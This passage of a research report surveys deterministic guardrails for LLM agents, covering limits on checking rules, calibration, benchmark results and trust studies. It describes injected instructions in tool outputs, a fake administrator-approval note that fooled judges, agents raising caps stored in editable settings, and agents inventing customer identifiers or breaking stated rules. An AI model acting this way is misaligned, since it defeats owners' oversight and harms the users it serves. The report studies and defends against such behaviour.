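The blocked transfer leaves the counter at 450, so Maria could still receive 50. Since Ray's theorem covers every sequence of proposals, the cap holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

If the assistant instead sends 300 and 150 to Maria and 100 to Ben, the same 550 leaves the account, but neither recipient exceeds the cap, so the guardrail correctly allows all three transfers. With ten recipients, the assistant could send 5,000 in a day. To limit the firm's daily losses, the owner would need a cap on the total for all recipients, which a guardrail can enforce just as exactly. The assistant could also send Maria 500 just before midnight and 500 just after. Ray assumes that a trusted clock assigns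 each transfer to a day, because a model that supplied the date itself could start a new total at any time.

Software can find some mistakes in rules before anyone uses them, but Ray shows that it can't always do even a very basic test, which is to check whether a rule could ever block anything. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, its rules can imitate any computer program. No algorithm can check all of those rules, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

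Caps, quotas, revocation and "log in before access" avoid this problem. Their counters only go up, so the analysis can treat all totals above the limit as the same. Recipients don't affect each other's totals, so analysing one recipient is enough. Ray's proof doesn't cover a cap that lets refunds reduce the total, although a guardrail can still enforce one as the agent runs. The per-recipient cap does block some transfers, so it would pass the test, and the result wouldn't show that the owner needed a different rule.

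### Rules that depend on meaning

In the rule on personal data, checking the list of approved recipients is easy. Ray's theorem covers the rest of the rule only if there is a reliable way to determine whether an email contains personal data. In practice, a keyword filter or a trained model does this. The guardrail then exactly enforces a different rule, which is that the assistant must not send unapproved recipients any email that the filter or model flags.

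Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce every possible text. They prove that a check can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every check gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a check were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could correct it with a list of those texts, and the corrected check would decide the policy, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

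It is decidable whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no check can determine for every program whether it will ever perform a harmful action. A program might, for example, run a calculation of unknown length and transfer money only if the calculation finishes. A monitor that can see and stop every action doesn't need to predict this, because it can block the transfer when the program attempts it. This is a strong reason to check an agent's tool calls instead of the scripts that lead to them. Checking the call doesn't help when the harm lies in the text of an email, because the check still has to judge that text before delivery.

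Amer and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't establish how often a check will be wrong in ordinary use. If the model's output has a maximum length, a perfect check exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to find it. The theorem also doesn't prove that "contains personal data" is undecidable, because nobody has defined the phrase precisely enough. Without an exact definition of which texts count, a filter can only approximate what people would say. Amer and colleagues recommend expressing such requirements as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker.

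Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of violations and the assistant makes 100 violating attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. If only one email in a hundred is a violation, the chance over 100 emails falls to about 2%. The same classifier could therefore be acceptable for an assistant that rarely goes wrong and useless against a persistent attacker. Independence is also an assumption. A classifier that gives the same verdict on the same text will catch all 100 copies of an email or none of them, while an attacker can keep changing the wording until something gets through. The daily cap has no such problem, because it blocks the hundredth excessive transfer as surely as the first.

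Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to show that a developer can improve the trade-off between misses and false blocks only up to a limit. For each miss rate, no rule or combination of rules using the same information can lower the false-block rate below a certain minimum.

Better information can help a check distinguish between actions that look the same. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical proposed actions and wording. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and, in the other, unauthorised case, from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both cases equal scores in the rest,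 so providing the source isn't enough if the model makes little use of it.

Sistla and colleagues rely on data labels instead, as CaMeL and FIDES do. In their example, an agent may upload a status report, but after it copies a confidential inventory into the report, the system blocks the same upload. The system can't track exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second as containing data from the first. This is the kind of stricter rule that Schneider described, and it caused the system to block 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs in tests on two sets of coding tasks, not counting runs that involved activity the system couldn't trace. Sistla and colleagues also exclude attacks that are harmful only because of their meaning and break no rule about where data may go.

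### What calibration can certify

A developer may be able to limit how often a classifier misses violations, even though they can't eliminate its errors. Suppose the developer collects 99 emails known to break the rule, has the classifier give each a risk score, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The guardrail blocks every email that scores at or above the threshold. If the next violation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 5%.

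Ray uses this method, called conformal risk control, to certify a limit on misses without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and future cases, so this particular threshold could still miss more than 5%. The certificate doesn't cover false blocks.

The method needs many examples. With fewer than 19 known violations, the only threshold that meets a 5% limit is one that blocks everything. If the limit covers a whole run of 100 steps, the simplest version divides the 5% among the steps, which leaves 0.05% for each and requires at least 1,999 known violations. Ray also describes a version that treats a whole run as one example, which avoids the division but requires a collection of complete runs that resemble future ones.

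In Ray's tests, 23 models judged 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. Only about half of the malicious instructions were available for calibration, so at a 5% limit every judge had to block everything. At a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. The judges saw only short instructions without any context, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a judge could do in a real system. They do show that when examples are scarce, a judge may have to block many permitted instructions to earn a certificate.

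An attacker can also make future violations look different from the calibration examples. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A developer could allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter limit, but only with a proven upper bound on how much an attack can raise the miss rate. Testing attacks can't provide that bound, because a stronger one may exist.

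### Why blocking changes what happens next

Many tests of classifiers use recorded actions. These tests show which actions the classifier would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next.

Ray describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs more checking, but this difference cannot appear in records of the agents running without blocks. Ray proves that no method can reliably predict from such records and the classifier's scores how much checking blocking will require.

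Ray also ran an agent with and without a guardrail on the same 389 tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 22 to how the agent responded to being blocked, although agents also vary from run to run for other reasons. With a stricter judge, the counts were 34 and 5. In a larger test of 949 runs, the stricter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and reduced task completion from 25% to 18%.

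The daily cap is guaranteed to hold however the agent reacts to a block, because the check applies to whatever the agent proposes next. Developers still need to run the agent with the guardrail in place to find out how many tasks it completes and what other harm it does.

### The conditions of a guarantee

The guarantee for the cap holds only if every action passes the check before taking effect, the agent can't alter the check, the state the check reads is accurate, the rule matches what its author meant, and the code is correct.

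Security engineers call the requirement that every action pass the check "complete mediation". Schneider illustrates it with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and some of those may be hard to find. An agent that can run any command has many ways to send one. Sistla and colleagues' system traces calls to the operating system, but even that doesn't let it follow data through a database or a background process that was already running. It can, however, detect and block such activity.

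An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own limits. If a cap is stored in a settings file that the agent can write to, the agent can raise the cap and then exceed the original limit without breaking the rule. The rules and running totals therefore have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

A correct rule fails just as easily when the information it relies on is false. The cap depends on the clock and the payment records, and data labels depend on someone having identified the sensitive files. In Sistla and colleagues' example, every file starts out as public unless the user has marked it as sensitive, so the system will let the agent upload any sensitive file the user forgot to mark.

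A rule may not match what its author meant, partly because LLMs often mistranslate English rules, as Dantas and colleagues found. Even a perfect translation can fail the owner if the English rule was wrong, as the per-recipient cap shows. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes it as unclear how many of the rules that organisations need can be written as code.

Proofs can help ensure that the code is correct. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They prove, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing prohibition and that a blocked action leaves the security labels unchanged. A user can also state a requirement, such as "the agent never obtains secret data", and prove that the policy meets it for action sequences of any length.

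These proofs concern simplified actions such as "copy" and "upload". Other software translates the computer's real activity into these actions, and Sistla and colleagues test that software instead of proving it correct. They generate chains of file operations, carry them out in many different ways and check whether the verdicts are correct. The guarantee also relies on the operating system, the network proxy and Lean itself. Users still have to trust all of this software, even though the policy's logic has been proved.

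### Whether one layer of enforcement is enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a single layer of enforcement is "categorically insufficient" for LLM agents. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Software can check the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot moves. It can detect that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure only from an observation of the building, and it can detect a resident stepping into the robot's path only while the robot is moving.

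Bensalem and colleagues then consider merging any two of these checks. If one check covers the plan and the building before the robot sets out, it has to rely on a guess about whether Room 15 is open. If one check covers the building and the robot's movement, the verdict on whether the robot may be there can change from moment to moment, so the movement controller can't rely on it. If one component covers the plan and the movement, it still has to perform two checks at different times, and nothing checks the building. They conclude that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers.

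They describe each layer's reliability as a probability. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three layers do their jobs, then

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each, the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.97, even if the layers tend to fail together.

They concede that one component could carry out all the stages internally. If so, their argument shows that checks must take place at several times, but not that several components must perform them. Schneider had already shown that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, and that a designer can combine them into a single monitor that rejects whatever any of them would reject. A guardrail that runs before every action also gets new information each time, so it can find on the tenth call, for example, that the owner has revoked access since the ninth.

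Bensalem and colleagues respond that hidden stages are harder to audit and that nobody can estimate each one's reliability separately. This is a good practical reason to keep the stages apart, especially when some rely on fallible models, but it doesn't show that a single layer can't work.

They also require approval of the plan before the agent observes anything, because physical actions are hard to reverse. But that is a reason to check each irreversible action before it happens, which a guardrail on tool calls already does. The assistant can read an invoice first, and the guardrail can still block the payment.

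The proof requires three kinds of check because it assumes that the agent, a robot, can do harm through its movements even after software has approved its plan and surroundings. An assistant that sends emails and payments has no movements to control, so it may need only two kinds of check, one on the request and one before each tool call. Timing still matters for such an assistant. If the owner approves a list of payments on Monday and revokes the assistant's access on Tuesday, a guardrail that checked only the list would let Wednesday's payments through.

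## Benchmark tests of agents with and without deterministic guardrails

An owner who has proof that the daily cap holds still doesn't know how often the assistant would have exceeded it, or whether the assistant still gets its work done under the cap. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Several of the tests below use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline or shop. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to follow. A run succeeds if the database ends in the state the benchmark's designers marked as correct.

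### Most safety benchmarks state no rule to enforce

A guardrail needs a specific rule to enforce, but most safety benchmarks don't provide one. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents that use tools. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety requirements. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport but isn't told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24%) gave only a broad goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks.

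Only seven benchmarks (9%) had requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, such as an airline rule against cancelling a booking once the customer has flown part of it. Another five benchmarks gave too little information to classify.

Five of those seven set rules for everything the agent does, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. Rules are easier to list for an agent with a dozen tools than for one that can operate a whole computer. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents had no such rules. The 85% figure reflects what researchers write down, which may differ from what companies need, since an airline, for example, has a refund policy even if a benchmark leaves it out.

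### Which requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then examined the policies of three benchmarks: τ²-bench, CAR-bench (a voice assistant in a car) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one. After removing statements that weren't requirements for the agent, they had 126 left and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%).

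The share was 42 of 51 for τ²-bench, 17 of 18 for CAR-bench and 34 of 57 for MedAgentBench. It was 86% for τ²-bench and CAR-bench combined, whose policies came with the benchmarks. The medical policy lowered the average, and it may not resemble what a hospital would require. Hong and colleagues made these judgements themselves, but they backed most of them with working code. The main exceptions were ten medical rules that needed expertise they lacked, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

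Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. Most of these checks compare a call's arguments with stored data, for example to make sure a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others enforce a schema, a fixed confirmation step or a fixed reply. The other five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of actions or tracking of data. Systems such as CaMeL are still useful because they mainly protect against instructions hidden in documents, while these policies mostly concern what a clerk may do.

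Hong and colleagues thought code probably couldn't enforce the remaining 33 requirements (26%). Some concern the agent's manner, such as a rule that the medical assistant must stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to make up information. Some set out how a conversation should proceed, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Others depend on interpreting what someone meant. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

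A developer can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is precise, but it would also block the tool when a customer writes "I want my money back".

### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of these checks by running agents with and without them. In both cases, the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

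| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with guardrails contained a violation. This was true by design, because the guardrails blocked violations with the same code that counted them in the unguarded runs. The unguarded runs are more informative because they show how often a model breaks a rule it has been given. In those runs, the medical agent committed a violation in 31 of 50 runs (62%) when a simulated user tried to manipulate it. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-5 broke the airline's rules much less often than GPT-4o.

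Task success was higher with guardrails in every comparison, but the gains on τ²-bench were small enough to be chance. GPT-5's gain of two percentage points there was one task out of 50. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. On MedAgentBench, however, an agent with the benchmark's original, more general tools and no guardrails succeeded 64% of the time, and the guarded agent's 67% wasn't significantly better.

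Hong and colleagues suggest, based on records of the runs, that the rise occurred because each block comes with a message about the rule the action would break, so the agent can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. On τ²-bench and MedAgentBench, the guardrails also changed some tools to ask for extra information, such as the customer's identifier, which may have affected what the agent did. CAR-bench needed no such changes, so its result best isolates the effect of blocking.

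### When blocking an action completes the task

The airline study *Reason Less, Verify More*, by Reddy, Challaram and Basu, explains in more detail how a block can raise task success. Without guardrails, 78% of the agent's failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids, so anyone reading the transcript sees a polite conversation and a completed request.

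Adding four checks, called gates, to an agent that used the small model GPT-4o mini raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs of each version. A repeat of the experiment with 750 runs of each found almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the estimated share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 14% to 33%, while the change on the other 24 could have been due to chance.

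Part of the reason is how the benchmark scores a run. If a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, the correct final database is one in which the reservation still exists. Blocking the cancellation preserves that state, even if the agent handles the rest of the conversation badly. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The gated agents passed this task in all 16 runs, and no ungated version passed more than once in 16. The gate used facts from the database, so it would block the cancellation even if the model accepted the customer's false claims.

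The gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them wrong according to the benchmark's own solutions. The baggage gate is just as deterministic, but it repeats a programming mistake, and 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were correct. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

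Gates add little where tools already enforce the policy. On eight shop tasks, where the tools reject most forbidden requests themselves, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. A bug that blocked corrected requests caused most of the drop. On another benchmark, which tests sequences of tool calls, the gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks that tempt the agent to break them, and found none. Their positive result therefore comes from one simulated airline, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had chosen them for. In a trial with the more capable GPT-5.2, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, with a margin of error from almost no gain to about 21 points.

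### The verifier tax

The customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed seems to contradict this result, because its guardrail blocked nearly all unsafe actions but few tasks ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. The original study doesn't support this explanation, and the guardrail it tested was a language model rather than a deterministic check.

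*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench. Some agents acted directly, while others made a plan and then submitted each action to a verifier, which was the same model with a different prompt. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system ran the last one anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

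The study separates success, meaning that the final database is correct, from safe success, which also requires that the agent broke no rule on the way. These are the results for agents that acted directly and for those whose verifier had the policy:

| Model and setting | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 billion, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
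| 20 billion, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 9 billion, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was close to zero even without the verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate. Adding the verifier hardly changed the success rate either. The "tax" the study demonstrates is mainly computation, since agents with a verifier called the model about twice as often and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. A deterministic check adds no model calls of its own.

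Safe success was rare mostly because the agents invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the lookup worked. The study attributes over 93% of the larger model's violations in the shop to such inventions. The verifier had instructions to approve every lookup, which probably explains why it stopped so many forbidden actions but left almost no run free of violations. Agents without a verifier also invented identifiers, so being blocked can't be the main cause of the inventions.

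Agents seldom recovered after a block, as Sah and colleagues stress, but they seldom succeeded without one either. Among runs with no tool errors, 18.7% of those with a verifier rejection succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those without. The success rate was much lower, at 7.7%, in runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

The two studies measured success the same way, but the guardrail's effect was about 12 points in one and close to zero in the other. The most likely reason is that the checks differed in what they could detect. The cancellation gate compared each request with the database and blocked the change that would have made the task fail. Sah and colleagues' verifier judged actions from a prompt and approved the most common violation. Sah and colleagues propose fixing this with a deterministic check that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session, but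 they didn't test it.

Blocking can still reduce task success, as the strict judge did in Ray's experiment. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. The size of the reduction depends on how many permitted actions the guardrail blocks and how well the agent can find a permitted alternative.

### Perfect scores and the rules behind them

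Agent-C, which checks the order of an agent's actions, achieved 100% conformance on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues measured 83.7% conformance for GPT-5 and 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without guardrails. Open models averaged 38% without guardrails and 82% with AgentSpec rules. AgentSpec's checks are deterministic too, but Kamath and colleagues note that its rules can't refer to the data that tools hold, such as who owns an order.

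Conformance here means that the agent's actions satisfied the rules as written in Agent-C's language. The shop's English-language policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal rule checks whether the payment method is the original one or has "gift_card" in its name. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore conform, unless another rule or the refund tool checks for these things.

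The share of tasks completed also rose under Agent-C, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the increase may come from tasks that the unguarded agent finished while breaking a rule.

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, had small language models decide how closely to scrutinise each new employee's access to company systems during onboarding. The options, from least to most strict, were standard scrutiny, enhanced scrutiny and mandatory human approval. Company policy required human approval for any manager, executive or contractor with high data access. The policy applied to 43 of 166 synthetic profiles supplied by a contact-centre company.

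The model Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 to a human. It chose "enhanced" for all of them, so it had apparently recognised some risk. Its overall accuracy on whether a profile needed human approval was still 74%, because most profiles didn't. Pacella and colleagues then added a rule-based floor:

final route = the stricter of (the model's choice, the minimum required by policy)

With the floor, all 43 profiles went to a human, which was certain in advance because the floor applies the same policy that defines the correct answers. The models had never seen the policy, so the original score of zero shows what happens when they have to guess a company's rule, not whether they would disobey a rule they knew.

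A plain rule with no language model also classified every profile correctly. In one run with the floor, code overrode Qwen2.5's choice for 143 of the 166 profiles, which leaves little reason to use the model. A floor also can correct only choices that are too lenient. Without the floor, another model, Llama 3.1, chose human approval for 41 of the 43 profiles that needed it, and a fallback rule for unusable answers caught the other two. But Llama 3.1 also sent ten other people for unnecessary approval, which a floor can't prevent.

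### Guardrails that predict consequences

Rules such as the cancellation policy depend on facts that the guardrail can look up when the agent acts. Some harm appears only several steps later, and developers have tried to prevent it with guardrails that use a language model to predict an action's consequences. These predictive guardrails aren't deterministic in this report's sense, but tests of them raise the question of whether safety improves because of a check's content or because the check interrupts the agent. The same question applies to fixed rules.

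*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could request them, and agents whose actions a guardrail could block based on them. On office-style computer tasks, optional predictions changed the four models' safety scores by −3.4 to +2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Blocking raised the score for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but lowered task completion for three of them. On simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe for one model and reduced it for the other three. Blocking also used about three times as many tokens on household tasks and six times as many on computer tasks.

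The researchers then replaced the predictions with useless ones. When one model received irrelevant text instead of a real prediction, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is of little use without a completion score.

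Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the message accompanying a gate's block may help the agent as much as the block does. They didn't test a gate with an uninformative message.

### A company tests its own assistant

Most of these benchmarks test agents that act as clerks and follow a company's policy. A personal assistant, like the one in the small firm, must do only what its user has agreed to. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested one such assistant, Fo, in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo.

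The tests took place in a simulated world of businesses and people, with a language model as the user. Some tasks contained a trap, such as a building manager who asks the assistant to email a moving company that the user never mentioned. The researchers compared two versions of Fo with three ordinary models that had only basic instructions. Both versions of Fo had Wajo's harness (the instructions, tools and other software around the model), and one also had guardrails. The study's "trust" rate is the share of trap runs without a violation. It measures trustworthiness, because it does not depend on anyone's attitude toward the assistant.

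| | Three base models | Fo's harness, no guardrails | Fo with guardrails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No unrequested contact | 45%, 68%, 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Private details kept private | 62%, 82%, 74% | 79% | 91% |
| All traps, no violation | 59%, 75%, 72% | 88% | 94% |
| Permitted actions carried out | 95%, 94%, 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Errands completed | 50%, 64%, 51% | 70% | 71% |

The row on permitted actions comes from tasks that closely resemble the traps, except that the user does want the assistant to act. Without these tasks, an assistant could score perfectly by refusing everything.

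The harness accounts for nearly all of the improvement on unrequested contact. The guardrails reduced the number of runs with a violation from six to five, out of 69. They seem to matter more for privacy, where violations fell from 9 in 43 runs to 4 in 44. Across all traps, the guardrails added 6.1 points (95% interval −0.6 to +13.9). Permitted actions fell by 2.3 points (−5.9 to +1.3). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either measure. The study is also weak evidence about deterministic guardrails because it doesn't specify whether Fo's are ordinary code or trained models.

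In the transcripts, the model with guardrails still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as it did without them, but the software held them until the user answered. In another task, the user asked the assistant never to copy his wife on emails to suppliers, and a supplier then added her to a thread. Without guardrails, the assistant said it would follow the rule but copied her in all three runs, while the guarded version left her out each time.

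The privacy guardrail also made mistakes that the scores don't reflect. In most of the messages it changed, it removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. No task failed as a result, but the recipient sometimes lacked information they needed.

A real user might notice those missing details and start checking every message, or might never notice and assume that the assistant was careful. The simulated user could do neither, and it answered the guarded assistant's messages about 0.8 times per trap run without tiring of them. Benchmarks can measure how trustworthy an agent is under the rules they test, but only studies with people can show whether a guardrail changes their trust.

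## What trust theory predicts and how a study can test it

Researchers studied how safeguards affect trust long before LLM agents existed, in settings such as online shops, business contracts, road safety and forecasting. Their work suggests four effects on the owner of a guarded assistant, which could all occur in the same person: the owner will trust the whole system more, give the assistant itself less credit, check its work less closely, and use it more if the owner keeps some control.

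### Safeguards and trust in the system

In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) define structural assurance as the belief that success is likely because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards exist. They distinguish it from trust in a particular product. Their questionnaire for students who used Oracle Developer, a database tool, measures structural assurance with statements such as "Product guarantees make it feel all right to use DBMS software" (DBMS stands for database management system). It measures beliefs about the product with statements such as "Oracle Developer is not going to fail me". They expect structural assurance to increase trust in the product.

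A guardrail fits this definition only loosely. Structural assurance concerns a whole type of technology and the institutions behind it, while the daily cap applies to only one assistant. The cap also blocks payments that would exceed it, whereas a guarantee only offers compensation.

McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004) had already tested the idea in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*. They asked 343 students to imagine that their landlord wouldn't repair the air conditioner and to look up their rights on an unfamiliar legal-advice website. Students who believed that the web had adequate legal and technical protections trusted the site more, both before and after visiting it. The link was modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.13 to 0.20. The study measured this belief but didn't manipulate it, so it doesn't prove that the belief caused the trust.

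The experiment did assign visible safeguards, showing some students a privacy seal and others a seal from an association of trial lawyers. Neither seal had a significant effect on trust, although 83% of the students remembered seeing the seal. Many didn't know what the privacy seal meant, and some suspected it was only there to make the site look careful. The site's perceived quality was much more strongly linked to trust than any other factor.

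A badge reading "Protected by guardrails" could fail for the same reasons. A specific statement such as "This assistant cannot send anyone more than 500 a day" might work better because the owner can understand what it rules out, but the experiment didn't test such statements.

### Credit for good behaviour

Research on contracts suggests that a control can reduce trust in the party it controls. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) in which one player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second player. If passed on, the money tripled to $24, and the second player could split it equally or keep $20 and return $4.

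The game had four rounds. Some first players heard that the second player had chosen a binding contract, then heard after two rounds that the second player had rejected it. All of them passed the money on with the contract, but only about 40% did without it. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and this share didn't drop in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that the contract had kept players from seeing cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness.

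An owner who removes the cap after a month may similarly have learned little about how the assistant handles money. But another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that a partner who rejects a contract may be planning to cheat. That wouldn't apply to an assistant, which doesn't choose whether its owner removes the cap. The contract also increased cooperation from about 86% to 100% while it lasted. A guardrail could likewise increase use of the guarded system without increasing trust in the agent.

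Robbins (2016) argues that constraints increase trust, but only to the extent that people attribute good conduct to the situation. On this view, an owner who credits the cap for the assistant's good record has good reason to trust the arrangement as long as the cap stays in place.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*. They set up markets in which employers offered wages and workers chose how much effort to make. They first showed employers examples of past workers who had behaved either well or badly, which raised or lowered the employers' initial trust. In the weakest version, employers could break their wage promises and couldn't recognise workers from earlier rounds. In the strong version, promises were binding and employers could track each worker's past performance.

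Higher initial trust produced large and stable gains only in the strong version. Trusting employers offered high wages, saw which workers responded with effort, and directed later offers to those workers. Enforcement helped employers discover who deserved trust, because workers could still choose their effort. The study measured gains from trade, not whether enforcement itself raised trust, so it doesn't refute Malhotra and Murnighan. Bartling and colleagues accept that sufficiently strong enforcement can replace trust.

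Which effect a guardrail has may therefore depend on what the owner can see. The owner learns something about the assistant from a log showing that it never tried to exceed the cap in 1,000 payments, or that the cap blocked 50 attempts. If the cap works silently, the owner can't tell whether the assistant ever tried to exceed it.

Software also differs from a business partner because it has no will of its own, so McKnight, Carter and Clay measure trust in technology by functionality, helpfulness and reliability instead of competence, benevolence and integrity. An owner may still have doubts about the people behind the software. Sitkin and Roth (1993) argue in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust* that formal rules and contracts address worries about reliability but not about values. A cap can reassure an owner about the size of payments, but not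 about whether the assistant's maker steers purchases towards suppliers that pay the maker a commission.

### Less checking

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, an idea known as risk compensation. Complacency is the related tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. Both suggest that an owner who knows about the cap will examine payments less carefully, although risk compensation can be a deliberate trade-off, while complacency is a lapse of attention.

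Experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A unit test, like a guardrail, is a fixed check that covers only what its author thought of. The finding doesn't show that these developers would read the code more carefully without the tests.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how trust in an AI relates to accepting its errors. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When the AI wrongly disagreed with their first diagnosis, they accepted its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct advice, compared with 40% otherwise.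 The experiment didn't assign trust levels, so differences between doctors could explain part of the pattern.

A guardrail could also make people more careful, since each visible block reminds them that the agent makes mistakes. If people check less instead, that may be sensible. When the cap stops every excessive payment, an owner who adds up the daily totals by hand would do better to spend that time reading emails. But the danger is that the owner also stops looking for errors that the cap doesn't cover.

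Designers can counter this tendency. In a separate test with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust was high, and the wait led them to accept wrong answers less often.

### Some control over the result

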